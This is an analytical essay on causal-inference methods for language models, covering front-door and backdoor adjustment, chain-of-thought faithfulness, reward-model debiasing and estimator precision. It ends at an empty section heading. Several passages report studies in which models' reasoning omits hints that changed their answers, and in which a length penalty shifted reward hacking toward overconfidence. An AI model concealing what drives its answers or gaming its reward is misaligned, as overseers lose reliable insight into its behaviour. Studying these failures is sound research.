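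### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Another kind of experiment plants a hint in the question and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that cues such as a suggested answer could change a model's choice without appearing in its chain of thought, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

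Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion and an answer key in the question's formatting tags, and all pointed to a wrong option. The models switched to that option in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

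These percentages depend heavily on the test. A second way of classifying the same responses gave an average of 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double the Anthropic figure. Young attributes the difference to plainer hints, a looser criterion and possible changes to the model. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mention such cues more often than older models do, but that this does not make them highly faithful in absolute terms.

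It also matters which text serves as the mediator. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added false cues to medical questions. The reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, omitted the cue in only 2% to 6% of cases. When the cue was a bare assertion of the wrong answer, the model's final response omitted it in 93% of cases. GPT-5.4 chose the asserted wrong answer 49% of the time, but frontier providers withhold the full reasoning, so anyone who adjusts such a model's answers from outside has to use the visible explanation, which is much less complete.

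Whether the reasoning mentions a hint does not settle how the hint acted. A professor's opinion can steer what the model writes without appearing in it, and a model can mention the opinion without relying on it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separated the two routes by combining questions and chains. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted answer. Then, averaged over questions:

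- direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning);
- indirect effect = p(original question, hinted reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning).

The first front-door condition requires the direct effect to be zero. Zaman and Srivastava used only reasoning chains that did not mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, all three of their smaller models showed a clear indirect effect on every task, but the direct effect was often about as large. The direct effect generally dominated when the formatting tags revealed the answer. The indirect effect was generally larger when black squares, a subtle cue, marked the correct answers in the examples and the suggested answer in the question.

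The direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. When Qwen-3-32B was given the answer key, the reasoning it wrote made the hinted answer less likely. A front-door calculation keeps only the indirect effect, so it could give a negative estimate for a hint that actually made the answer more likely.

Two other experiments suggest that the question also affects the answer directly, without passing through the written reasoning. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), the same internal features had similar effects on the answer whether or not the model reasoned in writing first. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) counted the reasoning steps that affected the answer. Adding a cue to the question sharply reduced that number in the 95 of 100 examples where the model gave the cue's answer, and seemed to change it little in the five where the model did not. The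 reasoning therefore mattered least when the question contained a shortcut that the model took, which is when an adjustment would be most useful.

### Does the bias enter the reasoning as well?

The second front-door condition requires that there be no open backdoor path from the question to the reasoning. The suspected confounder is the training text, which researchers cannot vary between questions because it is fixed for a given model. As a stand-in, they can add or remove a planted hint. The stand-in is imperfect because a hint is part of the question, and the front-door diagram allows the question to affect the reasoning. But if a hint that biases the answer also biases the reasoning, associations from the training text probably do too.

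Macar and colleagues tested this by moving reasoning from a prompt with a hint to one without it. They found 40 multiple-choice questions on which the hint, a professor's wrong opinion, raised a 14-billion-parameter model's chance of choosing the professor's answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the professor. They cut the chain after each sentence, added the part before the cut to the prompt without the hint, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. The more of the chain they included, the more often the model gave the professor's answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often in chains written under a hint.

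Linzmayer and Elhadad repeated the procedure with 40 medical chains from the same model. The chance of the wrong answer typically reached one half about 35% of the way through the chain when the hint was fabricated clinical evidence, and 72% of the way through when it was a bare assertion. They did not compare these with ordinary chains, so the late rise may partly reflect how chains in general reach an answer near their end. Both studies are also open to doubt because the researchers chose chains that had reached the hinted answer, and a chain that reached the same wrong answer by accident would also push the model towards it.

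Macar's group also studied a bias that they had not planted. Qwen3-8B judged whether to interview a job candidate, and the researchers varied only the name on the application, using names stereotypically associated with Black or White women or men. The name changed how often certain kinds of remark appeared in the reasoning, and some of these remarks affected the decision. For instance, calling the candidate overqualified made the model more likely to reject them. This is close to the sort of bias that front-door prompting is supposed to remove, and it acted through the mediator, the written reasoning.

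The two conditions are also hard to satisfy together. A chain of thought usually ends by stating its conclusion, and a model that has just written "the correct answer is D" will nearly always answer D. Holding such a chain fixed makes the first condition almost true by construction. But the mediator then contains the answer, so anything that biased the answer has also biased the mediator. Removing the concluding sentence makes the mediator less trivial but leaves more room for the question to affect the answer directly. *CASE* describes a related risk in training, where forcing the reasoning alone to determine the answer may produce chains that simply reveal it.

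The adjustment can remove some of the bias even when the mediator is biased. In the smoking example where the trait also affected tar, the formula removed a little over half of the bias. The hint experiments do not measure how strongly the training text affects each part of the process, so how much bias the formula would remove from a language model's answers is unknown.

### Harder questions depend more on the reasoning

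Defenders of the chain of thought can reply that many of these questions are easy enough for a model to answer without its reasoning, whereas a long calculation would require it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested this by changing one step in a correct chain, deleting everything after it and having the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, the final answer was then wrong in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The model's ordinary accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%.

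The edits to GSM8K changed numbers or operations, while the others changed statements, so Jia and Mu also ran the missing combinations of edit and task. Edited statements led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases on GSM8K, while edited numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. They conclude that difficulty matters far more than the kind of edit. But the kind of edit can matter too, since in their results edited statements caused errors in less than a quarter of cases on the same arithmetic task. Models also make more mistakes of their own on hard questions, which may account for part of the trend, although the wrong continuations reused more of the planted text than the ones that recovered.

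Different methods may explain why the GSM8K result seems to contradict the test by Bao's group, where corrupted reasoning reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy to 1.8%. Bao's group corrupted numbers throughout the chain and asked for the answer immediately, whereas Jia and Mu changed one step and allowed further reasoning. Gemma may have corrected the error in writing or ignored it. Jia and Mu tried to distinguish these cases, but the share of recoveries classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions given to the model classifying them.

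They also began only with questions that the model had answered correctly, a common choice that can distort the result. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, edited steps in arithmetic tasks and measured how often the model changed its answer appropriately. Counting only tasks that GLM-5.3 had originally answered correctly raised this rate by 7.4 percentage points. If A is an appropriate change and C a correct original answer, each coded as 0 or 1, the distortion is exactly

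Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

For example, suppose half the tasks are easy, with 90% correct answers and 80% appropriate changes, and half are hard, with 50% and 40%. If correctness and appropriateness are unrelated within each half, the true rate of appropriate changes is 60%, but the rate among correctly answered tasks is 66%, because more of those are easy. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 42.8% of the gap that Pan and Pan measured. A correct answer can also be a collider, since both sound reasoning and a shortcut can cause it, but their detector found no shortcuts in the main experiments.

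How difficult a task is depends on the model. On seven of the eight tasks that Lanham's group studied, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. Models also relied less on their reasoning when there were fewer numbers to add. A task that meets the first condition today may therefore stop meeting it when a stronger model can solve it without writing out the steps, and GPT-3.5's result on GSM8K may not hold for current models.

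The condition comes closest to holding for long calculations and deductions that a model cannot complete without writing out intermediate results. It is least plausible for familiar facts and quick judgements. Sentiment classification is probably a quick judgement, yet it provided the best evidence that Causal Prompting reduces bias. Harder questions do not help to meet the second condition, because an answer that depends more on the reasoning is also more affected by the reasoning's bias.

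## Why simple and heuristic causal diagrams fail on complex tasks

In an appendix to *Causal Prompting*, Zhang and colleagues criticise other work that combines causal inference with language models. They say four papers rely too much on heuristics (rules of thumb) instead of following a causal model, and two use diagrams that are too simple for complex tasks. They make this criticism in one sentence and give no reasons. It is largely fair to the two papers examined below, one from each group, but much of it also applies to *Causal Prompting*.

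### One paper from each list

*A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* (Wang, Mo et al., 2023) studies models whose answers rely on learned associations with a name instead of on the given text. Given the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99", GPT-3.5 classified Gates as Microsoft's founder, although the sentence describes him as a visitor.

The diagram used by Wang and colleagues has three variables: the text X, the names in it E, and the answer Y. Both X and E affect Y. The arrow between X and E may point either way, and Wang and colleagues call the two versions equivalent because both fit any observed data equally well. But the two versions can imply different effects of intervening on X. Suppose each variable is 0 or 1, E takes either value with equal probability, X matches E in 80% of cases, and P(Y = 1 | X, E) = 0.1 + 0.4X + 0.4E. If E causes X, then E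 is a confounder and the effect of X on Y is 0.40. If X causes E, then E is a mediator and the effect is 0.64, the same as the raw difference. The backdoor formula gives 0.40 in both cases, but in the second case that is only the part of the effect that does not pass through the names.

The data also lack the overlap that the formula requires, because the names are part of the text. A sentence about Bill Gates cannot occur with the value "Steve Jobs" for E.

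Wang and colleagues state the backdoor formula but use a different procedure. For models they could train, they took the vector for each piece of a name and found its three nearest neighbours among the model's word vectors. During training they replaced the original vector with a random point in the region these neighbours enclose, and at test time they replaced it with the region's centre. For GPT-3.5, they replaced each name with a placeholder and told the model that the placeholder could stand for the original name or either of two similar ones. Neither procedure takes the frequency-weighted average over all names that the formula requires, so the criticism that they rely on heuristics is correct.

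The heuristics still work, though. On relation extraction, the task in the Gates example, the first procedure raised the F1 score of the language model RoBERTa from 62.3 to 68.0 on a test set with changed names. On the ordinary test set, the score fell from 71.1 to 70.8. This suggests that the method removed a shortcut, whether or not the diagram is right.

*Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) contains an example of an over-simple diagram with two variables, a review and its star rating. The question is which causes the other. Some reviewers list the good and bad points and then work out a rating. Others choose a rating on impulse and write a review to justify it.

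To tell whether a review or its rating came first, Lyu and colleagues used the peak-end rule from psychology, which holds that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. They inferred that the review came first if the rating was closer to the average sentiment of all the sentences, and that the rating came first if it was closer to the average sentiment of the most extreme sentence and the last one. By this test, the review came first in 56% of 34,851 Yelp reviews.

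The rule assigns one of two diagrams to every review, so it cannot detect a third, such as one in which a bad meal causes both the rating and the review. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams leave out confounders, mediators and colliders. They also had no record of how anyone wrote a review, so they could not check the inferred causal directions.

One of the two sample reviews shows how fragile the rule is. Its five sentences scored 4.57, 4.67, 4.53, 4.20 and 1.60 for sentiment on a 1-to-5 scale, and the reviewer gave four stars. The plain average is 3.9 and the peak-end average is 3.1, so the rule puts the review first. But the last sentence, which advises readers to ask for two dipping sauces because one isn't enough, is praise that the program wrongly scored as a complaint. If that sentence had scored 4.5, the two averages would have been 4.5 and 4.6, and the rule would barely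 have favoured either direction.

Lyu and colleagues then gave language models prompts containing one causal story or the other. For reviews classified as rating-first, GPT-4's F1 score was 62.6 with an ordinary prompt, 76.8 with the matching story and 72.5 with the wrong story. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on whether the story had the right causal direction. For review-first reviews, the score was higher with the wrong story (58.6) than with the matching one (54.2).

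### The critics' own diagram

Zhang and colleagues draw arrows from the hidden confounder U to the prompt X and the answer A, but not to the chain of thought R. They concede that U may also affect R, and that separate hidden factors might link the prompt to the reasoning and the reasoning to the answer.

Their first defence is that such diagrams are very difficult to handle and that earlier work also assumes a single confounder. They cite ten papers for this, including the study of names that they criticise elsewhere for relying on heuristics. Difficulty is a good reason to start with a simple diagram, but the effect that the missing arrow represents is just as likely to exist.

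They also argue from the observation that models often reason correctly at first and go wrong only when they derive the answer. If so, the bias would enter after the reasoning, and U would not need an arrow to R. But in their jewellery example, the chain of thought included the mistaken choice of the gadgets, so the error was already part of R.

Finally, clustering many chains can help against an occasional bad chain, but it cannot remove a bias that most of the chains share, because the method weights each cluster by its size. A biased line of reasoning can therefore still dominate, although the paper says clustering prevents this. The paper also says that correct demonstrations improve the chains. Demonstrations may well improve the answers, but they do so by changing the reasoning, so they do not justify a formula that assumes the original reasoning was unbiased.

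Another problem is that Zhang and colleagues describe U partly as the model's implicit reasoning, which the model may follow instead of the reasoning it writes down. A model can only reason about a question after receiving it, so implicit reasoning is an effect of X, not a cause. The path X → implicit reasoning → A bypasses the written chain and breaks the first front-door condition.

They did not test their method against branching techniques such as tree of thoughts, in which a model explores several lines of reasoning and can return to earlier ones. They explain that these techniques would need diagrams with loops and many mediators. The loops can be avoided by treating a second visit to an idea as a new, later variable. The front-door criterion also allows many mediators in principle, since the mediator M can be a group of variables. The practical obstacle is estimation, because a whole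 tree of reasoning almost never occurs twice, so there would be little data on any particular value of M.

### Missing arrows and merged confounders

Some recent papers describe their diagrams as heuristics. *ViD* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduces gender bias in vision-language models by controlling how image and text tokens attend to one another. It describes its causal model as a "conceptual heuristic" that is not formally identified.

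In the paper's equations, hidden biases U affect Z, the model's combined representation of image and text, and also affect the output directly. The paper's list of arrows omits the one from U to the output. The paper then argues that fixing the image features makes the causal part of Z independent of U. But the equation for Z contains U, so fixing another of its inputs does not remove U's influence. Blocking some attention connections does not guarantee independence either, because the remaining weights can still carry the bias.

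The method nevertheless raised LLaVA's gender-bias score on one set of photographs from 0.67 to nearly 1, where 1 means least biased. LLaVA's accuracy at detecting whether objects were present hardly changed. As with the study of names, a method based on a faulty diagram can still be useful, and its success is not evidence that the diagram is right.

Drawing several confounders as one can do more harm. Take the possibility that Zhang and colleagues mention, with U1 affecting the prompt and the reasoning, and U2 affecting the reasoning and the answer:

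X ← U1 → R ← U2 → A, together with X → R → A.

Let X be whether a prompt contains a certain cue, R whether the reasoning favours option B, and A whether the answer is B. U1 and U2 are separate coin tosses. The cue appears with probability 0.8 if U1 = 1 and 0.2 otherwise, and

- P(R = 1 | X, U1, U2) = 0.1 + 0.4X + 0.2U1 + 0.2U2
- P(A = 1 | R, U2) = 0.1 + 0.4R + 0.4U2

The true effect of the cue on the answer is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The raw difference is 0.21, because prompts with the cue also tend to have U1 = 1. The front-door formula gives 0.27, which more than doubles the error. Its first step keeps the bias from U1 and estimates the cue's effect on the reasoning as 0.52 instead of 0.40. Its second step adds a bias from U2 and estimates the reasoning's effect on the answer as 0.51 instead of 0.40.

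A diagram with a single U between X and A does not show this risk, because the front-door formula is correct for that diagram. Merging the two factors into one variable would be harmless if someone measured and adjusted for every combination of their values, but it is dangerous when the merged variable lacks an arrow that one of the factors has.

### Does the image cause the label?

The direction of an arrow often depends on how the data was collected. If annotators look at photographs and name what they see, the image causes the label. But if a researcher collects handwritten digits by asking people to write a seven and recording the request as the label, the label causes the image.

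Suppose half the requests are for a seven, and 95% of the images that look like a seven come from those requests. Then P(label = 7 | image looks like 7) is 0.95. If someone alters an image to look like a seven, the earlier request does not change and neither does the label, so P(label = 7 | do(image looks like 7)) is 0.5. A network that learned the second probability perfectly would ignore the image and be useless for reading digits.

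In reviews, too, the input may not cause the label. If a customer chooses two stars and then writes a complaint, rewriting the complaint as praise does not change the number of stars. Backdoor adjustment then estimates the wrong quantity, P(Y | do(X)), even if the confounder is recorded perfectly. Most designers want a predictor that ignores the background of an image or the wording of a review, and they need to define that goal without assuming that the input causes the label.

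Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use such a definition for models that score written answers. If Z is an irrelevant property, such as length, and T(z) is the prompt and answer as they would have been with Z = z, then the score r should satisfy

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′.

Counterfactual invariance means only that the score would stay the same if an irrelevant property changed. Someone still has to decide which properties are irrelevant and what else would change with them. For example, cutting an answer from 100 words to 50 also removes some of its content.

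### A diagram of the data mistaken for a diagram of the model

Even a correct diagram of the training data may be wrong for the trained model. As with a fixed image network, no hidden factor confounds the input and output of a language model whose weights no longer change. Its answer is a function of the prompt X, the weights θ and the random numbers ε used in sampling:

A = f(X, θ, ε).

The random numbers do not depend on the prompt, and weights that never vary cannot create an association between prompts and answers. Therefore

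P(A | X = x) = P(A | do(X = x)).

A user who types a prompt already performs the intervention, so sending the same prompt 100 times and counting the answers estimates both quantities.

The model can still be biased. If it calls Gates a founder in 90 of 100 runs but answers "visitor" once somebody changes the name, the name caused the wrong answer. The unwanted association in the training text has become a causal effect inside the model. A front-door calculation that met every condition would keep this effect and return the model's ordinary, biased answers. If *Causal Prompting* improves on those answers, the improvement comes from changing the prompts and the voting, not from removing confounding between X and A.

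The argument requires X to include everything the model receives. Suppose a company switches to a better model in the same month that its customers start asking about tax. The date then affects both the questions and the quality of the answers, which confounds any comparison between answers to tax questions and answers to other questions. Hidden instructions and earlier messages can have the same effect.

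It also does not cover studies in which X is a single feature of the prompt. Polite prompts may also be clearer, so comparing them with rude ones can confound politeness with clarity. But researchers who control the prompts can write the same request politely and rudely, and then they need neither adjustment formula.

Zhang and colleagues could instead mean an effect in the training data. Writers' subjects and habits influence both how they word a question and the answer that appears beside it, so U varies from text to text and does confound the two. P(A | do(X)) would be the distribution of answers if someone assigned the wordings to writers at random. But here A is an answer written by a person, and R is that person's reasoning. Chains of thought sampled from a trained model are not observations of the writers' reasoning, so they cannot simply replace it as the mediator.

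U can also be interpreted as varying between models trained on different texts. A method that uses a single model then involves only one value of U. U would also have no arrow to the prompt unless people chose their prompts to suit the model.

### Causal Graph Routing: averaging three diagrams

Some researchers respond to over-simple diagrams by using several at once. *Causality is all you need* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) argues that one diagram is not enough for answering questions about images. In its example, a photograph shows a church and the question asks on which days people usually visit the building. Biases in the training photographs may affect how the network recognises the church, and irrelevant facts from an outside knowledge base may affect the step from "church" to "Sunday".

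Their system, Causal Graph Routing, has several layers, each with three parallel blocks:

- One block assumes that there is no confounder.
- One carries out an approximate backdoor adjustment, using 20 retrieved facts as the confounder.
- One carries out an approximate front-door adjustment, using a dictionary of clustered training features.

Each layer computes a weighted sum of its blocks' outputs, using learned weights that sum to 1. During training, a setting gradually sharpens the weights so that one block can dominate. Xu and colleagues describe this as choosing a suitable method for each example, but in their equations the weights are parameters of the layer and do not depend on the example.

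With six layers, Causal Graph Routing answered 75.5% of questions correctly on VQA 2.0, a standard test. The best earlier model in the comparison scored 75.1%, and the best without large-scale pre-training scored 72.9%. Some of the gain may come from better image features, because Causal Graph Routing used features from BLIP-2, a model released in 2023, while the earlier models date from 2021 or before. On classifying newsgroup posts by topic, it scored 86.5%, against 85.6% for the best earlier model. On court cases, it led by 0.1 or 0.2 points, depending on the measure.

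The ablations compare different numbers of blocks:

| Version | VQA 2.0 (%) | Newsgroup posts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One block per layer | 69.35 | 84.40 |
| Two blocks per layer | 70.03 | 85.00 |
| Three blocks, ordinary weights | 70.91 | 86.30 |
| Three blocks, sharpened weights | 71.20 | 86.50 |

The complete system scores 71.20 in this table and 75.46 in the main results. Xu and colleagues do not explain the gap, which could come from a different test split or less training data. The first two rows are averages over the possible choices of block, so they don't show whether the backdoor block did better than the block with no adjustment. Adding blocks also makes the network larger, so the natural comparison would have been three ordinary attention blocks of the same size.

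Xu and colleagues interpret the weights as probabilities that one diagram is a "sufficient cause" of another. In Pearl's work, the probability of sufficiency concerns events, such as whether smoking would have produced disease in a person who neither smoked nor had the disease. Diagrams are competing assumptions about the same world, and one does not cause another. The formula built from these probabilities can also exceed 1, in which case its result is not a probability. If each of the three methods gives an answer a probability of 0.8, and every sufficiency term is 0.5, the formula gives 2.4. The network avoids this by making its weights sum to 1.

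A weighted average of the three estimates usually has no causal meaning. In the smoking example where the trait also affects tar, the raw difference is 0.53, backdoor adjustment with the recorded trait gives the true effect of 0.24, and front-door adjustment gives 0.36. Their average is 0.38, which is not the effect under any of the three diagrams. A weighted average is correct if all the weight goes to a correct method, or if the errors happen to cancel.

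Averaging can give a best guess under uncertainty when the weights represent how likely each diagram is to be true. Causal Graph Routing instead learns its weights by predicting answers in the training data. This rewards fitting P(Y | X), so training does not specifically favour the block with the right diagram. If the photographs and the retrieved facts have different confounders, both sets of confounders belong in a single larger diagram, from which researchers can derive one formula or find that none exists.

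### Several biases at once in reward models

Reward models are an example of what can happen when a designer treats linked biases separately. A reward model scores answers, and a language model learns to write answers that score highly. Reward models often favour long answers, so many researchers subtract a length penalty from the score.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested such a penalty on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. They subtracted λ × (number of tokens)/100 from each score, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four models at each setting. As the penalty increased, the averages changed as follows:

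| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answers (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

There was no statistically significant change in accuracy on multiple-choice questions or in how often the model gave in to a user's mistaken objections. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

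Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to exploit the reward model moved from length to confidence. To see how this can happen, suppose a cautious sentence gains 1.5 points for its length and loses 1 point for sounding unsure, so including it raises the language model's reward by 0.5 points. Without the reward for length, the same sentence lowers the reward by 1 point, so the language model learns to leave it out. The reward model penalized unsure wording from the start, but the reward for length had outweighed the penalty.

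The experiment does not show that this is the only mechanism. Shorter answers also leave less room to recall facts before settling on an answer, which could lower accuracy even if the reward for confidence stayed the same. The rise in stated confidence was small compared with the 15-point drop in accuracy.

Tests of the reward model alone may miss the problem. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias or overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They constructed cases with the same reward model, correction and test data, but different language models at the start of training. The outcomes differ because the language models go on to write different answers.

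One paper recommends testing the answers a language model produces after optimisation, starting from at least two different models, and tracking length, confidence and flattery together. None of the 30 published works it surveyed on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to certify success. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) correct five biases together: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. They use 500 examples to look for neurons in the reward model whose activity rises or falls with each feature. When the model scores a new answer, they replace the activity of those neurons with its median value. They alter 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and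 0.085% in FsfairX, a larger one.

Their diagram contains no confounder. The answer x affects the score r directly and also through the selected neurons m:

x → r and x → m → r.

Holding the mediator m fixed leaves the direct effect. This approach suits a model with fixed weights better than a backdoor or front-door diagram does, because it treats the bias as an unwanted path inside the model. Researchers can also set m themselves instead of inferring what would happen if they did.

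The neuron method changed overall accuracy only slightly on RM-Bench, a test of reward models. GRM's accuracy rose from 68.0% to 68.6%, and FsfairX's fell from 71.3% to 71.2%. On the hard questions, where the better answer has the plainer style, GRM improved from 45.7% to 47.6%. Correcting for length alone brought accuracy on those questions to 67.0%, but reduced it on the easy ones from 86.7% to 69.5%. The neuron method reduced accuracy on the easy questions by only half a point.

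Shinoda and colleagues also used the corrected reward models to select training examples for language models. Llama-3-8B trained on examples selected with GRM won 47.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's answers, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The neuron method raised the win rate to 50.1%, and a simple length penalty lowered it to 40.2%. But when the judging controlled for length, the length penalty did best, with a win rate of 44.5% against 41.9% for the neuron method.

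In one of the paper's experiments, correcting for length may have replaced one bias with another. Gemma-2-9B used an average of 0.50 exclamation marks per answer after training with GRM's choices. Correcting GRM for length alone raised this to 0.66 with one method and 0.62 with another, while the neuron method left it at 0.49. The paper doesn't report how much the results varied across training runs, and the increase did not occur with FsfairX.

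The five biases also interact in ways the diagram cannot represent, because it groups all the selected neurons into a single variable, m. Correcting the biases together was meant to improve accuracy, but it made both reward models slightly less accurate on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the interventions interfere with one another. They also list the simple diagram as a limitation, because a bias may be spread widely through the network or bypass the chosen neurons. The selection method is also risky, because a neuron whose activity rises with length may also respond to useful detail.

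### Checks that can expose a wrong diagram

Many diagrams imply that certain variables are independent, and data can contradict this. In Wang, Zhao and colleagues' diagram for reward models, a score that is invariant to length must also be statistically independent of length. They therefore group answers by length and add a training penalty when the distribution of scores differs between groups.

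As they acknowledge, independence is necessary for invariance but does not guarantee it. A reward model might add a point for long answers to maths questions and subtract a point for long answers to casual ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the scores can look unrelated to length overall. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar problem when they retested a published length correction. Across all prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original. Testing independence separately for each kind of prompt would catch such failures.

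Whether a score should be independent of length also depends on the diagram. If thorough answers are both better and longer, a good score should be related to length, and forcing independence would make it miss some of the real quality. Some errors in a diagram also pass every independence test. The two diagrams for names and text differ only in the direction of the arrow and fit exactly the same data, so choosing between them requires an experiment or knowledge of how people wrote the texts.

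When researchers plant a bias in the training data, they know in advance what a correct result should look like. Wang, Zhao and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests the correct answer but expresses doubt. They added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response 80% of the time and to the rejected response the other 20% of the time. A model trained on these pairs can learn to reward the phrase instead of the content. Testers can then add or remove the phrase and see whether the score changes, or reverse the 80/20 split.

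This test covers only part of flattery, because the user's suggestion is always correct, so agreeing with it is honest. Questions with wrong suggestions would distinguish agreeing with the user from answering correctly. More generally, researchers who plant a bias should include the causal arrows that a method's diagram leaves out. To test *Causal Prompting*, they could train models on texts in which a known factor influences the questions, the written reasoning and the answers, then vary its influence on the reasoning. If the error grows with that influence, the missing arrow from the factor to the reasoning matters.

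When nobody can rule out a missing arrow, sensitivity analysis calculates how much the result would change if it existed. In the example where the trait also affects tar, a front-door study would estimate the effect of smoking on tar as 0.72 and the effect of tar on disease as 0.51. Suppose the influences simply add up, and the hidden trait inflates each estimate by b. The true effect of smoking on disease is then (0.72 − b) × (0.51 − b), which gives the following values, calculated before rounding:

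| Inflation of each step (b) | True effect of smoking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 |

In that example, the steps were inflated by 0.12 and 0.11, and the true effect was 0.24. A researcher who did not know this could still report that smoking raises the risk, unless the trait accounts for all of the 0.51. The size of the effect is much less certain, since correcting for an inflation of 0.20 would cut the estimate by more than half. The researcher could choose plausible values of b by looking at how strongly age and other measured factors affect each step.

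## What each adjustment costs in data, precision and computing

A researcher who has recorded both the confounder and a valid mediator can use either adjustment, and with unlimited data the two give the same answer. With a limited sample, one can be much less precise than the other. They also differ in how biased they are when some of the conditions fail, and in how much computing they need, especially if each term of the formula requires running a large network.

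### Precision when both methods are valid

A method's precision is limited by the size of the smallest groups it compares. Among the 1,000 people in the smoking example, the smallest groups for backdoor adjustment are the 100 non-smokers with the trait and the 100 smokers without it. For front-door adjustment, they are the 50 smokers without tar and the 50 non-smokers with it.

The table gives the standard error (the typical size of the random error) of each estimated effect for samples of 1,000 people. The second and third rows each show the result of changing one relationship in the example.

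| Population | Backdoor | Front-door |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.037 | 0.041 |
| 99% of people with the trait smoke, and 1% of those without it | 0.158 | 0.042 |
| 99% of smokers have tar, and 1% of non-smokers | 0.037 | 0.153 |

Each method is least precise when its overlap condition barely holds. The true effect is 0.32 in the first two rows and 0.39 in the third. In the second row, the random error of backdoor adjustment is about half the size of the effect, and a researcher would need roughly 18 times as many people to regain the original precision. These figures come from large-sample formulas, which are rough here because the rarest groups have only about five members.

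Gupta, Lipton and Childers (2020), in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Observed Confounders and Mediators*, derived the general result for linear relationships. With Z as the recorded confounder, their model is

X = dZ + noise

M = cX + noise

Y = aM + bZ + noise

The true effect of X on Y is ac. Let σ_X², σ_M² and σ_Y² be the variances of the three noise terms, σ_Z² the variance of the confounder, and V = d²σ_Z² + σ_X² the total variance of X. For a large sample of n cases, the variances of the two estimates are approximately

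backdoor: (a²σ_M² + σ_Y²) / (nσ_X²)

front-door: [c²(b²σ_Z²σ_X²/V + σ_Y²)/σ_M² + a²σ_M²/V] / n

The backdoor variance grows without limit as σ_X², the variance in X that the confounder does not explain, approaches zero. The front-door variance also grows without limit as σ_M² approaches zero. Gupta and colleagues proved that either method can be more precise than the other by an arbitrarily large factor.

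A very noisy mediator also increases the variance, because the last term of the front-door formula grows with σ_M². The variance is therefore lowest at an intermediate noise level. In one of the paper's simulated settings, σ_M² was 0.05 and the ideal value would have been about 2.5. By the formula, raising σ_M² to that value would cut the front-door variance from 516/n to about 20/n.

When both the confounder and M have been recorded, combining the two methods can give a more precise estimate than either alone. The combined estimator takes the effect of X on M from the front-door method, then estimates the effect of M on Y while holding the confounder fixed instead of X. It can therefore use the variation in M that X causes, which front-door adjustment discards. The table gives n times the variance, calculated from the formulas for the paper's two simulated settings, both with a true effect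 of 50.

| Setting | Backdoor | Front-door | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ_Z² = 1, σ_X² = 0.05, σ_M² = 0.05 | 120 | 516 | 19 |
| σ_Z² = 2, σ_X² = 0.01, σ_M² = 0.1 | 1,100 | 252 | 72 |

The combined estimator loses the main advantage of front-door adjustment. It no longer holds X fixed in the second step, so any unrecorded confounder will bias it.

Gupta and colleagues also tested the estimators on 747 children from a trial of home visits, with simulated mediators and outcomes. The combined estimator had a smaller error than either adjustment alone in both settings. The paper's text contradicts its results table on which single adjustment did better in each setting.

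The formulas can also guide data collection. If a study can afford to measure only the confounder or only the mediator, researchers can put rough guesses about the noise terms into the formulas to judge which is more useful to measure. In some cases the best use of a fixed budget is to record the confounder for some people and the mediator for others.

### Bias when neither method is valid

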